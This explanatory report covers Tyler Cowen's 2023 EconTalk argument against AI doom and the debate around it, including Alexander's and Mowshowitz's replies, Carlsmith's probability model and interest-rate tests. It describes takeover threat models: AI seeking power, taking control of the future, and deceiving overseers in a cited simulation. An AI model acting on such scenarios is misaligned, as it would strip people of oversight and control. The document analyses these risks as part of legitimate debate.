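# Tyler Cowen's case against AI doom on EconTalk (2023)

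## What is the episode, and what dispute did it join?

In the EconTalk podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 15 May 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen explains to the host, Russ Roberts, why nobody has yet persuaded him that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. EconTalk lists the episode's length as an hour and a minute. The dispute had begun seven weeks earlier on Cowen's blog, and several of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI had already joined it.

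Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia. According to *Tyler Cowen*, a post on the Stanford blog Book Haven, he also directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, co-founded the economics blog Marginal Revolution and hosts an interview podcast. The post's headline comes from his remark to the magazine *The Point*: "I've never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". Roberts introduces himself on EconTalk as a member of Shalem College in Jerusalem and of Stanford's Hoover Institution. EconTalk is part of the Library of Economics and Liberty, and the show's archive goes back to 2006.

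Cowen and Roberts are old acquaintances. Cowen had interviewed Roberts on Conversations with Tyler in *Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator* (2019), where he asked him about the economist Friedrich Hayek and they discussed where classical liberalism, the politics of free markets and limited government, had gone wrong. So when Cowen warned on EconTalk against giving the state more power in the name of AI safety, Roberts already shared much of his suspicion of the state.

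The rest of Cowen's remark to *The Point* concerns AI turning people into paper clips. The idea comes from a well-known thought experiment in which a very capable machine is told to make paper clips, has no other goal, and uses up everything within reach, including people. It acts without malice, following instructions that didn't capture what its makers wanted. Researchers use the term *alignment* for the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, and the paper-clip machine is an example of alignment failing.

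Most people who worry about such failures are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They regard it as an existential risk, a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. "AI doom" is the usual shorthand for advanced AI causing either outcome.

### What the two camps disagree about

*AI risks* (2023), a post on the blog Further or Alternatively, divides dangerous things into two groups. Some, such as fire, smallpox, hippos and asteroids, are dangerous to people even when nobody is using them. Others, such as knives, opiates and grand pianos, do harm only when people use them badly or carelessly. Those who expect AI doom think advanced AI will belong in the first group, but the blogger puts it in the second.

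The blogger's evidence is that computers had learned to play chess, draw pictures and write essays without ever resisting being switched off. Even when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to talk as though it had thoughts and feelings, Microsoft simply stopped it. This was a reasonable description of the chatbots of early 2023, which waited for someone to type a prompt. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the worry is about systems that are more capable than people and can act by themselves. The blogger also concedes that one shouldn't extrapolate a trend forever.

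Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, firmly holds the opposite view. He had been writing about the danger for about twenty years when he said in EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023) that everyone on earth will die once AI becomes smarter than people, and that humanity is neither prepared for the risk nor able to manage it. He thinks the makers of a superintelligence will fail to get it right on their first try. In a comment that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #12* (2023), he added that today's developers can't get ordinary AI to do what they want even on the twentieth try.

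The camps disagree partly because they choose different base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, used as a first estimate. If the comparable cases are earlier technologies, the estimate for AI doom is low, because people have feared many of them and humanity is still here. The estimate is much higher if the comparable cases are meetings between a more intelligent species and a less intelligent one, such as the dodo and the Neanderthal, which *AI risks* mentions. Counting past cases can't settle which comparison is right, since AGI would be new in the respect that matters.

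### From the open letter to the podcast

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought they were asking for too little.

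Cowen's post appeared on Marginal Revolution on 27 March. He argued from radical uncertainty, which is uncertainty so deep that nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them well-founded probabilities. He considered AI doom one distant possibility among a great many. By 30 March, *AI risks* could cite several responses. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had taken issue with Cowen, the economist Noah Smith had broadly agreed with him, and Mowshowitz had disagreed "at really quite some length". Cowen had also replied to Alexander.

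Alexander gave the dispute its best-known phrase when he accused Cowen of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, his name for inferring "it will be fine" from "we cannot know what will happen". Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote about how to argue under such uncertainty in a LessWrong post that Mowshowitz discusses. He advised people who fear AI doom to make claims that others could engage with even if those others thought the future far more uncertain.

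In March Cowen had doubted that anybody could foresee the outcome. In April he returned to the subject on Marginal Revolution with a different complaint, asking why people who claimed to foresee it had not made their case in peer-reviewed papers. He pressed the same point on the podcast.

Roberts had started discussing the subject on his own show before either the letter or Cowen's post appeared. On 6 March he interviewed the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel about Hoel's two recent essays on AI. The interview came out on 3 April as EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023), and in it Hoel described the latest AI systems as a threat to the whole species. Yudkowsky's episode, number 892, followed on 8 May, and Cowen's, number 893, came out a week later.

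Cowen answers Yudkowsky by name, but he may not have heard Yudkowsky's episode before recording his own. Hoel's conversation was released four weeks after it was recorded, so the release dates are weak evidence of when Roberts recorded each guest. Yudkowsky had publicly held the position Cowen was answering for years.

On 16 May, the day after Cowen's episode appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that he wanted a new government agency and mandatory licences for sufficiently powerful AI models. Mowshowitz covers the hearing in the same issue as the European Union's draft rules, which he read as in practice a ban on open-source models. He also cites a survey in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI "poses a risk to civilization" and 22% disagreed. In March Cowen had been arguing mainly with bloggers, but by mid-May legislators and the head of the leading AI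 company were discussing the sort of state control he warned against.

### What Cowen argued

Cowen (2023) announced the episode in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, where he reprinted EconTalk's official description and said he did not know whether a full transcript would follow. This report uses that description for the outline of the episode and as its only source for what he said about freedom, the state and jobs. Cowen's own words on the burden of proof come from two clips transcribed in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk).

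The description begins with the demand that the worriers make a more convincing case. In the first clip, Cowen introduces this demand with a complaint he attributes to Yudkowsky's side, that they have been writing up their concerns for twenty years and no one listens. He says his own view is "quite different". He says he has been inviting them to join the discussion and has asked well-informed people whether anyone has a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end.

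Cowen wants a formal model, meaning a set of explicit assumptions, in mathematics or code, from which anyone can calculate a conclusion and check it. He compares AI risk with COVID and climate change, for which researchers have produced many models. A sceptic can look at one of those models, decide whether to like it and compare it with data. For AGI and existential risk, he says in the second clip, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." The forum post turned his challenge into a prediction market on whether he would publicly acknowledge such a model by 15 October 2023.

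Cowen argues that the people who predict AI doom have not yet done what would oblige others to believe them. He does not claim to have shown that doom is impossible or even very unlikely, and in the same clip he says that he doesn't think any idea should be dismissed.

How much Cowen's request achieves depends on who should bear the burden of proof. If people may build new things until someone demonstrates a danger, he is right to ask the worriers for that demonstration. But many of them think that whoever proposes to build a machine more capable than any human being should first show that it is safe. On that view the burden falls on the developers, and Cowen could as fairly have asked OpenAI for a model of how the world survives. Appealing to the burden of proof can't settle which side should bear it. That requires an argument about what is at stake on each side, which his second theme addresses.

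According to the description, Cowen thinks the worriers are "too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state" over a risk that is far from certain. Mowshowitz reports that in the Yudkowsky episode the host, Roberts, brought up the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 2% and still wanted to go ahead. Roberts called that insane, so he evidently did not think that uncertainty alone was a reason to carry on. To win him over, Cowen would have needed the other half of his complaint, that the remedies are themselves harmful and dangerous.

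Roberts was alarmed by a 2% risk of extinction, but Yudkowsky, who had come to warn him that everyone would die, said that 2% would be very good odds and that he would take them. Mowshowitz agrees, though he would want to keep pushing the figure down. Yudkowsky's answer narrows his disagreement with Cowen, since it shows that he doesn't object in principle to running a small risk of extinction for the sake of what AI could bring. He objects because he thinks the risk is enormous.

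Mowshowitz had heard that Yudkowsky's episode went badly but found it better than that, although he thought it had too much jargon. He recommends the video over the audio because Roberts's face often shows when an argument has made sense to him, and sometimes when it hasn't. Roberts later interviewed Mowshowitz in *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress*, an EconTalk episode released on 7 August 2023. Mowshowitz's theory there is that discussion of extinction risk stays shallow because people assume one has to be either for technological progress or against it. A person can want faster progress in nearly everything and still want AGI delayed, but the description of Cowen's episode can be read partly as presenting the same two-sided choice, with worriers and the state on one side and freedom on the other.

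The last theme in the description is how AI might change various parts of the economy and the job market. Cowen and Roberts had discussed this years earlier in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on Inequality, the Future, and Average is Over*, an episode about Cowen's book, in which he tried to predict whose skills would complement smart machines and who would struggle. They returned to the subject in EconTalk (2026), recorded on 24 February 2026, where Cowen said he was not worried about AI's effects on the workplace and wanted college classes to spend significant time teaching students to use AI.

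## Does radical uncertainty weaken the case for AI doom?

Cowen argued that nobody can predict where AI leads in his post of 27 March, Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). His reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. The press helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but no one is good at the medium or long term.
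2. AI is a technology of this kind, so every specific account of its long-run effects is unlikely to be right. Extinction is one such account, "a distant possibility, just like every other future".
3. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and destruction is also easier to describe. People who reason about the future from a blank page find it harder and harder to see how everything hangs together, while the case for catastrophe takes a single word ("boom!"). The longer they argue, the more pessimistic they become.
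4. The correct response is therefore "radical agnosticism". Arguing with the pessimists on their own terms is a mistake, because it feeds the illusion that somebody can predict the outcome.

Cowen still wants people to work on alignment, as they work on improving every other technology. He has funded some alignment work through Emergent Ventures, a grant programme where he makes the final decisions.

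Cowen had given a different reason for his doubts shortly before GPT-4 came out. In an interview with *The Point*, excerpted in *Tyler Cowen*, he said he saw no evidence for a machine uprising because the software doesn't think and can't act on the physical world as it would need to. Anyone can check that claim against the next generation of machines, and it gets weaker as people connect AI to more tools. Agnosticism about the long run is much harder to refute, since no advance in AI would count against it.

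The historical premise also has problems. In *Thinking about Life with AI*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, Justin Weinberg remarks that saying AI will overturn most people's lives as unforeseeably as fire did is itself a bold prediction. He adds that speculation can be worthwhile despite uncertainty, and cites a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about life in the year 2000. In his view, it anticipated video calls and easy-to-clean fabrics but failed to imagine that "the housewife of 2000" might be an odd idea. A commenter replied that the article actually has her hosing down waterproof furniture and melting plastic dishes down the drain. Weinberg conceded that he might have been too charitable, which makes the example support Cowen's position instead.

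Cowen also said that nobody could predict the recent progress in AI. According to a reply on the blog For Our Posterity, some people did predict it, and they are now the ones worried about controlling AI. This is a fair point about capabilities but weaker evidence about extinction, because it's easier to foresee that a bigger model will perform better than what will happen to the world afterwards.

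### Hayek and *Stubborn Attachments*

Cowen writes that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian" has to take over and pull them away from worrying about extinction. Hayek's best-known idea is that the knowledge an economy runs on is spread among millions of people, so no one person could collect it all or predict how the whole economy will adjust. For example, a city gets its bread every morning although nobody could write down the plan. In *Austrian economics and AI scaling* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen describes growing up on Hayek and related thinkers, who saw knowledge in terms of how the parts of a system fit together.

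This is the best support for his claim that long argument leads to pessimism. Someone at a desk can easily imagine a society breaking down, but can't list the thousands of small adjustments that would save it. That is a good reason to lower the pessimists' estimates, though it doesn't show by how much. But the adjustments Hayek described are made by people pursuing their own plans, and the two camps disagree about whether such adjustments would still benefit people once the most capable participants are machines.

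Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* deals with uncertainty on a larger scale. He explained its argument to Rob Wiblin, of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018). Stopping at a traffic light changes the timing of other people's days, which changes which children they conceive and eventually the course of world history. People who judge actions by their consequences might therefore despair of judging any action. Cowen's solution is to pursue a goal large enough to "stand above the froth of the uncertainty", and he chooses the highest sustainable rate of economic growth. Mowshowitz read the March post as this philosophy applied to AI.

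The solution works for traffic lights because nobody has any reason to think that stopping makes a future Hitler more likely instead of less, so the unknown effects cancel out. People who fear AI doom think they do have reason to believe that AI makes catastrophe more likely. Extinction would also end growth, as Cowen recognised in the interview when he stressed the word "sustainable". He holds that the welfare of future people counts as much as that of people alive now, so losing the whole future would be an enormous loss. Earlier drafts of the book had much more on existential risk. He cut that material because other books had covered the subject, and said he had never repudiated any of it.

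Some of his other answers to Wiblin are hard to reconcile with the March post. Asked about genetic engineering, which he thought might matter more than nuclear weapons, he said most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried", because civilisation was on an acceptable path and a huge new event could disturb it. He also used numbers to discuss the very long run, supposing a 63% chance of progress and a 37% chance of retrogression to show how one might compare their expected values. He thought humanity would most likely last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. So in 2018 his agnosticism about a radical technology came with worry and rough probabilities. By 2023 he thought the acceptable path was ending whatever anyone did, but that argument is separate from the one about prediction.

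### Alexander's three readings

Alexander replied within three days, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). He thought people had made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive. When nobody has any idea when something will happen, he wrote, the answer sometimes turns out to be "soon". He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so he expected humanity to survive. He couldn't work out what the strong version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three possibilities.

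Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill humanity, and that without a strong argument to the contrary we should assume AI won't either. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was safe to ignore because it had no precedent. For AI, he estimates the base rate each camp relies on. None of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, a rate of about 0%. On about a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species has succeeded a less intelligent one, and the older species disappeared each time, a rate of about 100%. His prehistory is rough, since some of those species coexisted for long periods, but he is right that Cowen gave no reason to prefer the first rate.

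Cowen may instead have meant that a danger nobody can prove should count as zero. Alexander compares this with the first weeks of COVID, when doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't. Alexander says people have to make a best guess in such cases. He complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1%, 33%, or the 5 to 10% that a survey had found to be the median estimate among AI researchers.

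The remaining possibility, and the closest to what Cowen wrote, is that the future could go in very many ways and extinction is only one of them. Alexander returns to his example of the alien starship. The aliens might be missionaries, or scientists, or long dead, or looking for uranium to refuel their reactor. If they kill everyone in only one of a hundred such stories, the chance of that seems to be 1%, and inventing another hundred stories would halve it. Alexander objects that the stories are not equally specific or equally likely.

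If all outcomes are treated as equally likely, the probability of doom depends on how they are divided. Suppose someone lists 100 equally likely outcomes of advanced AI, and humans lose control in only one of them, by dying out. The probability of doom is 1%. If she replaces that outcome with ten different ways of dying out and again treats everything on the list as equally likely, ten of the 109 outcomes are fatal, and the probability rises to about 9%. If she instead divides the future into two equally likely outcomes, one in which humans keep control and one in which they lose it, the chance of losing control is 50%, even though she has learned nothing about AI since making the first list.

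All three figures come from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be given equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for a die because its six faces are physically alike. Possible futures have no comparable symmetry, so ignorance alone doesn't justify a probability of 1% or 50%.

Alexander runs into the same problem at the end of his post, where he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Only one of these three statements can be true: AI kills everyone, AI leaves people alive but powerless, or people stay in charge. At 50% each, their probabilities add up to 150%. He is more convincing when he adds that anyone with a different number needs a specific case for it. That applies to his own 33% as well as to Cowen's "distant possibility".

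A person can also decide what to do without settling on a probability of doom. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were so high. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (0.001 times a population of just over eight billion). His calculation doesn't depend on the total risk, though the 0.1% is an assumption. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues for precautions even if there is only a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade.

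Cowen agrees with them about research but disagrees about caution. Professional habit hardly explains the disagreement. In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh said economists are uncomfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale, especially when the probabilities are uncertain. But Cowen had spent years on existential risk before he cut it from his book.

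### Mowshowitz's objection about control

Mowshowitz shares most of Cowen's enthusiasm for growth and technology. He objected to the move from "every specific scenario is unlikely" to "doom is unlikely". A life insurer can't say how a particular customer will die, and each cause of death at each age is improbable, but the customer will certainly die. Mowshowitz thinks humans losing control is similar, in that the outcome is far easier to predict than the route. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

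- People will build AI that is more intelligent than they are, works faster and can make copies of itself.
- Someone will give it an ambitious goal. Programmers were already trying to turn GPT-4 into an agent that pursued goals.
- For almost any such goal, the most reliable method is to take control of the future, and the AI will be capable of it.
- People will fail to prevent this.

He regarded doom as the natural default, though not as 99% certain. He also disagreed with Cowen about fire, arguing that an early human could reasonably have predicted that a species with fire would spread, dominate the Earth and destroy much that other animals valued. In his view, later inventions turned out well for people because people were the only intelligent beings directing them, and AI could change that.

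Cowen's agnosticism doesn't refute this argument, because Mowshowitz doesn't have to specify when or how AI would cause doom. But his four premises are still predictions, and their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. To bring the total down to 1%, a sceptic would have to give each premise only about a 32% chance, and would need reasons for those judgements about AI.

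Cowen draws one such reason from Hayek. In the 2024 Marginal Revolution post, he says it makes little sense to call something "3x smarter" than before, because knowledge is uneven and nobody can assess the intelligence of one part of a system on its own. If he is right, "more intelligent than people" is too vague to use as a premise. A machine might be far better than anyone at mathematics and still depend on people for electricity and repairs. This answers Mowshowitz better than agnosticism does, but the answer is incomplete, because a machine would only have to surpass people at whatever determines who is in control.

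Mowshowitz weakens his case when he argues that agnostics should expect doom. He says a true agnostic should consider most possible minds or most possible arrangements of matter, nearly all of which are worthless by human standards. This argument again relies on the principle of indifference, but AI companies don't pick minds at random. They train them on human writing and select for behaviour that people want. That may or may not be enough to prevent doom, and we can't find out by counting possible minds.

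### Did Alexander misread Cowen?

Cowen answered Alexander on 30 March 2023 in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*. He called Alexander's version of his argument "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote" and listed what it left out, including historical reasoning, Hayek, China and the "critical point that this is all happening anyway". He also said Alexander had ignored Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's category for situations in which nobody can calculate the odds. He added that plenty of arguments don't fit the categories of LessWrong, the forum where many people who fear AI doom write.

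Alexander and Cowen drew opposite lessons from the pandemic. Alexander recalled officials who took a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. Cowen recalled public health experts who were too narrow to see how everything fitted together. He saw the same narrowness in the signatories of the open letter, and asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were among them.

Part of Cowen's complaint is justified. Alexander quotes the passage about all futures being distant and then, as though it followed directly, the line "So we should take the plunge". Five paragraphs separate the two in Cowen's post. In them, Cowen raises the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that the old stability is ending anyway, that AI offers great benefits and that China would not wait. Alexander left out these premises for going ahead,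 along with Cowen's support for alignment work. Cowen also expected a large amount of disruption and thought the good would considerably outweigh it, which is different from writing that everything would be fine.

Alexander's reading is fair on the size of the risk. Cowen wrote that putting extinction on a par with other distant possibilities "simply should not impress you very much", and he gave no reason to think that the fatal outcomes are few or improbable. Appealing to Knight doesn't help him, because he can't call extinction distant if nobody can calculate its odds. One common rule for choosing without odds is to compare the worst cases, which favours caution unless the worst result of waiting is just as bad.

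Alexander responded in a comment. He linked both replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, where he noted that some of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood the original post. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander held that the politics of stopping AI had little bearing on whether building it was dangerous, and that the two questions should be answered separately. He compared the situation to climate change. If China won't stop burning coal and American officials care more about beating China, that is a serious problem to solve but not a reason to give up. Mowshowitz found the comparison useful, but added that humanity had been lucky with the climate because clean energy turned out to be cheap, while safe AI might not be. He described the exchange as a failure to communicate.

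### Cowen's later challenge to the worriers

Cowen gave a more guarded version of his view of history when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about his book on the greatest economists. Patel asked whether the mistakes of past intellectuals stop mattering in the long run. Cowen said that it had worked that way so far, thanks to economic growth, and that the future "may or may not bring us the same". They were talking about ideas in general, but the caveat also applies to using fire and the printing press as reassurance about AI.

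Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that by September 2026 Cowen had been challenging people worried about AI risk to make predictions an investor could use. In one version of the challenge, he says that anyone concerned about existential risk should short the market, meaning hold positions that pay off when share prices fall. If they answer that they don't want to gamble, he replies that, given their other views, they would be hedging.

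A hedge pays out when things go badly, but money is no use to people who are dead. Shorting the market would suit someone who expects a slow and visible collapse while the exchanges stay open. Someone who expects AI to make companies richer until people lose control of it should buy shares, and Yglesias says AI safety people have mostly given him this kind of investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off well. Cowen's challenge is also hard to reconcile with his own post of March 2023. If nobody can foresee where AI leads, investors can't either, and high share prices are no evidence that humanity will survive it.

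## Do people who predict doom owe the world a formal model?

Cowen first asked for a formal model about two weeks after writing that nobody could foresee where AI leads. In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he described asking GPT-4 for the leading attempt to publish a paper on AGI risk in a major refereed science journal. The paper had to include "a formal model or calibration of some sort" and work towards showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4's answer listed a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, with the caveat that it had no calibration, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, with the caveat that it wasn't a journal article. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed. He had also asked several people who ought to know, one of whom immediately answered "zero".

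He added that none of this meant the claims about extreme risk were wrong. But he thought that if the chance of extinction was 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, and people who believed the whole future was at stake should be obsessed with doing it. He asked young readers what they would infer if a less emotional field lacked such a model. On EconTalk he also criticised the very long online pieces that worriers wrote instead, which stack up arguments and raise anxiety. He called this bad practice under almost any theory of risk communication.

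The lack of a refereed model is strong evidence against a danger only if researchers would probably have published one had the danger been real. Epidemiologists very likely would have, since thousands of them have data and established methods. Few people were working on AGI risk in 2023, most of them published on forums, and nobody had observed the thing they were trying to model. The missing papers were therefore only weak evidence that the danger was small, though they were better evidence that nobody could justify claiming 99% certainty.

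Cowen listed three papers he had looked at that were "not close to counting": Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI; *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo and two colleagues; and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The last is mainly a research agenda.

Ngo replied in the comments, and Cowen reprinted the reply on Marginal Revolution. Ngo agreed that alignment researchers should have tried harder to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, an article in *AI Magazine* by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He had written his own paper to establish power-seeking AGI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought most people who found the hypothesis credible would want to investigate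 it further, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

That is a good argument for research, which Cowen already supported, but a weaker one for restricting AI. A government deciding whether to halt an industry would want to know whether the risk is 10% or 90%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Of the three papers, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) comes closest to what Cowen requested. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He breaks the danger into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

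| Premise | Probability | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
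| Some systems in use do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith thought making AI safe enough in practice might not be so hard, since developers can train strongly against any power-seeking they observe, and tests should reveal many problems before release. He also saw a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of human control everywhere. Governments and companies might finally act after a trillion-dollar disaster.

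In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing only the first two premises produces nearly the same figure. A reader who now takes for granted that people can build such systems and have strong reasons to do so can divide the original 5.1% by 52%, the combined probability of those two premises, and get about 10% without becoming more pessimistic about alignment.

Carlsmith warns readers to put very little weight on the numbers. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the overall probability. But a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. He also says he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for being worried about it.

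### Would Cowen count this as a model?

Carlsmith's report contains explicit assumptions and a calculation anyone can check. By that standard, Cowen was wrong to say on EconTalk that nobody had produced a single model. But he had compared AI risk with COVID and climate change, where models are tested against data. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people each patient infects, predict next month's cases and find out within weeks whether she was wrong. Nothing that happened in 2023 could have shown that the 40% probability Carlsmith gave his third premise should have been 10% or 80%.

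An economist would probably also expect a model to include actors with incentives, such as AI companies, regulators and the AI systems themselves, and to show how their actions lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith's calculation instead uses his own estimate of the chance that AI will seek power. Cowen considers this structured opinion. Many of his critics call the structure a model and think structured opinion is the best anyone can do on such a question.

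The most elaborate reply of this kind came from the project Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR). *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, August 2023) presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument with about 150 components. Users can enter their own probabilities, compare them with those of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and decide how much weight to give broader considerations such as past technologies. The median reviewer's answers imply a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. When the project fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers, about a tenth of it lay above 17% and a twentieth above 27%. Some reviewers aren't included in the total because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

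Martin and colleagues acknowledge that two experts on AI risk may give 15% and 80% for the same question, which would be unusual for two meteorologists forecasting rain. They doubt that anyone could defend a decision based on an average of such answers. They hope instead that a model can improve the argument, and cite as precedent a dispute over how to decommission the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies and fishermen had been deadlocked for decades until a model led them to discuss particular assumptions, after which 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. Using a model this way answers Cowen's request to see the worriers' assumptions and talk about them, though the parties in Santa Barbara were arguing about platforms they could inspect.

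Joe Brenton, who had set up the prediction market on Cowen's challenge, thought MTAIR might persuade Cowen to acknowledge that a model existed. Samuel Martin, one of its makers, replied that it plausibly was a model of how the world is supposed to end. He thought it fair to use mathematics for the technical steps and expert judgement or war games for the political ones. People take the risk of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan seriously, even though nobody has a mathematical model of whether it will happen. This is a good answer to the demand for mathematics but a weaker one on data, because people who study war have many past wars and crises to learn from.

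Cowen's reaction to a simpler model suggests that data mattered most to him. A commenter under *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* wrote a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deception than people are at oversight. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

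Other people pointed him to existing models of AI and growth, including Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and Tom Davidson's model of how fast it will take off. Those models contain equations and data, but they are about how soon machines could do most human work. A person can accept them without believing that the machines will then kill anyone.

### The test by market prices

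Economists can also look for signs of doom in what investors pay. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) They start from a standard equation:

r = ρ + x + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, and the other terms represent reasons people want to be paid for lending. They are impatient (ρ). A yearly risk of extinction (x) means they might not live to spend the money. And they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. The last reason depends on how fast consumption grows (g) and how quickly extra money loses its value to them (γ, which also measures their aversion to risk).

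Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%. With no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone comes to believe in a 3% yearly risk of extinction, the rate rises to 6%. If they instead expect AI to raise growth to 30% a year and kill nobody, the rate rises to 31%. Either expectation should raise rates, so Chow and his colleagues took low long-term rates as a sign that investors expected neither outcome soon.

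The test works well against extreme forecasts. A 90% chance of extinction within ten years means a yearly risk of more than 20%, and no government borrows at anything near the rate that implies. But the test can hardly detect Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%. Spread over the 49 years to 2070, that comes to about 0.1% a year, which would raise a 3% interest rate to 3.1%. Alexander's 33%, spread over fifty years, would add about 0.8 percentage points. American ten-year real rates rose by more than two points in 2022 alone, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Even if bond traders were perfectly informed, interest rates could reflect a risk of several per cent without anyone being able to detect it.

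Share prices are even harder to interpret. A higher interest rate makes future profits worth less today, but AI may also make those profits much larger, so the equation doesn't clearly support Cowen's advice to short the market.

The bet that follows from the equation is to borrow at a fixed rate and spend the money now. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck, who recalls hearing Cowen suggest something like this, thinks heavy borrowing is a bad idea even for people who expect AGI soon, because they would be staking far too much on a single belief and would still owe the money if the world survived. Refusing to borrow is therefore poor evidence of insincerity. In the same post, the user grants that there may be a case for holding shares in chip makers.

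### Economic models published since the podcast

Cowen soon got a formal treatment of AI and extinction from an economist, Charles Jones of Stanford. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) works out when a society should continue with AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. It circulated as a working paper in November 2023 and was published the following year in a refereed journal of the American Economic Association.

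The answer depends heavily on γ. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) summarises the results for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being however rich people already are, and they should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2 or 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain little from a fourth television and would prefer more years to enjoy what they have. But if AI also halves mortality by curing diseases such as cancer, the acceptable risk rises to about 25% even when γ is 3, because people are exchanging one risk of death for another.

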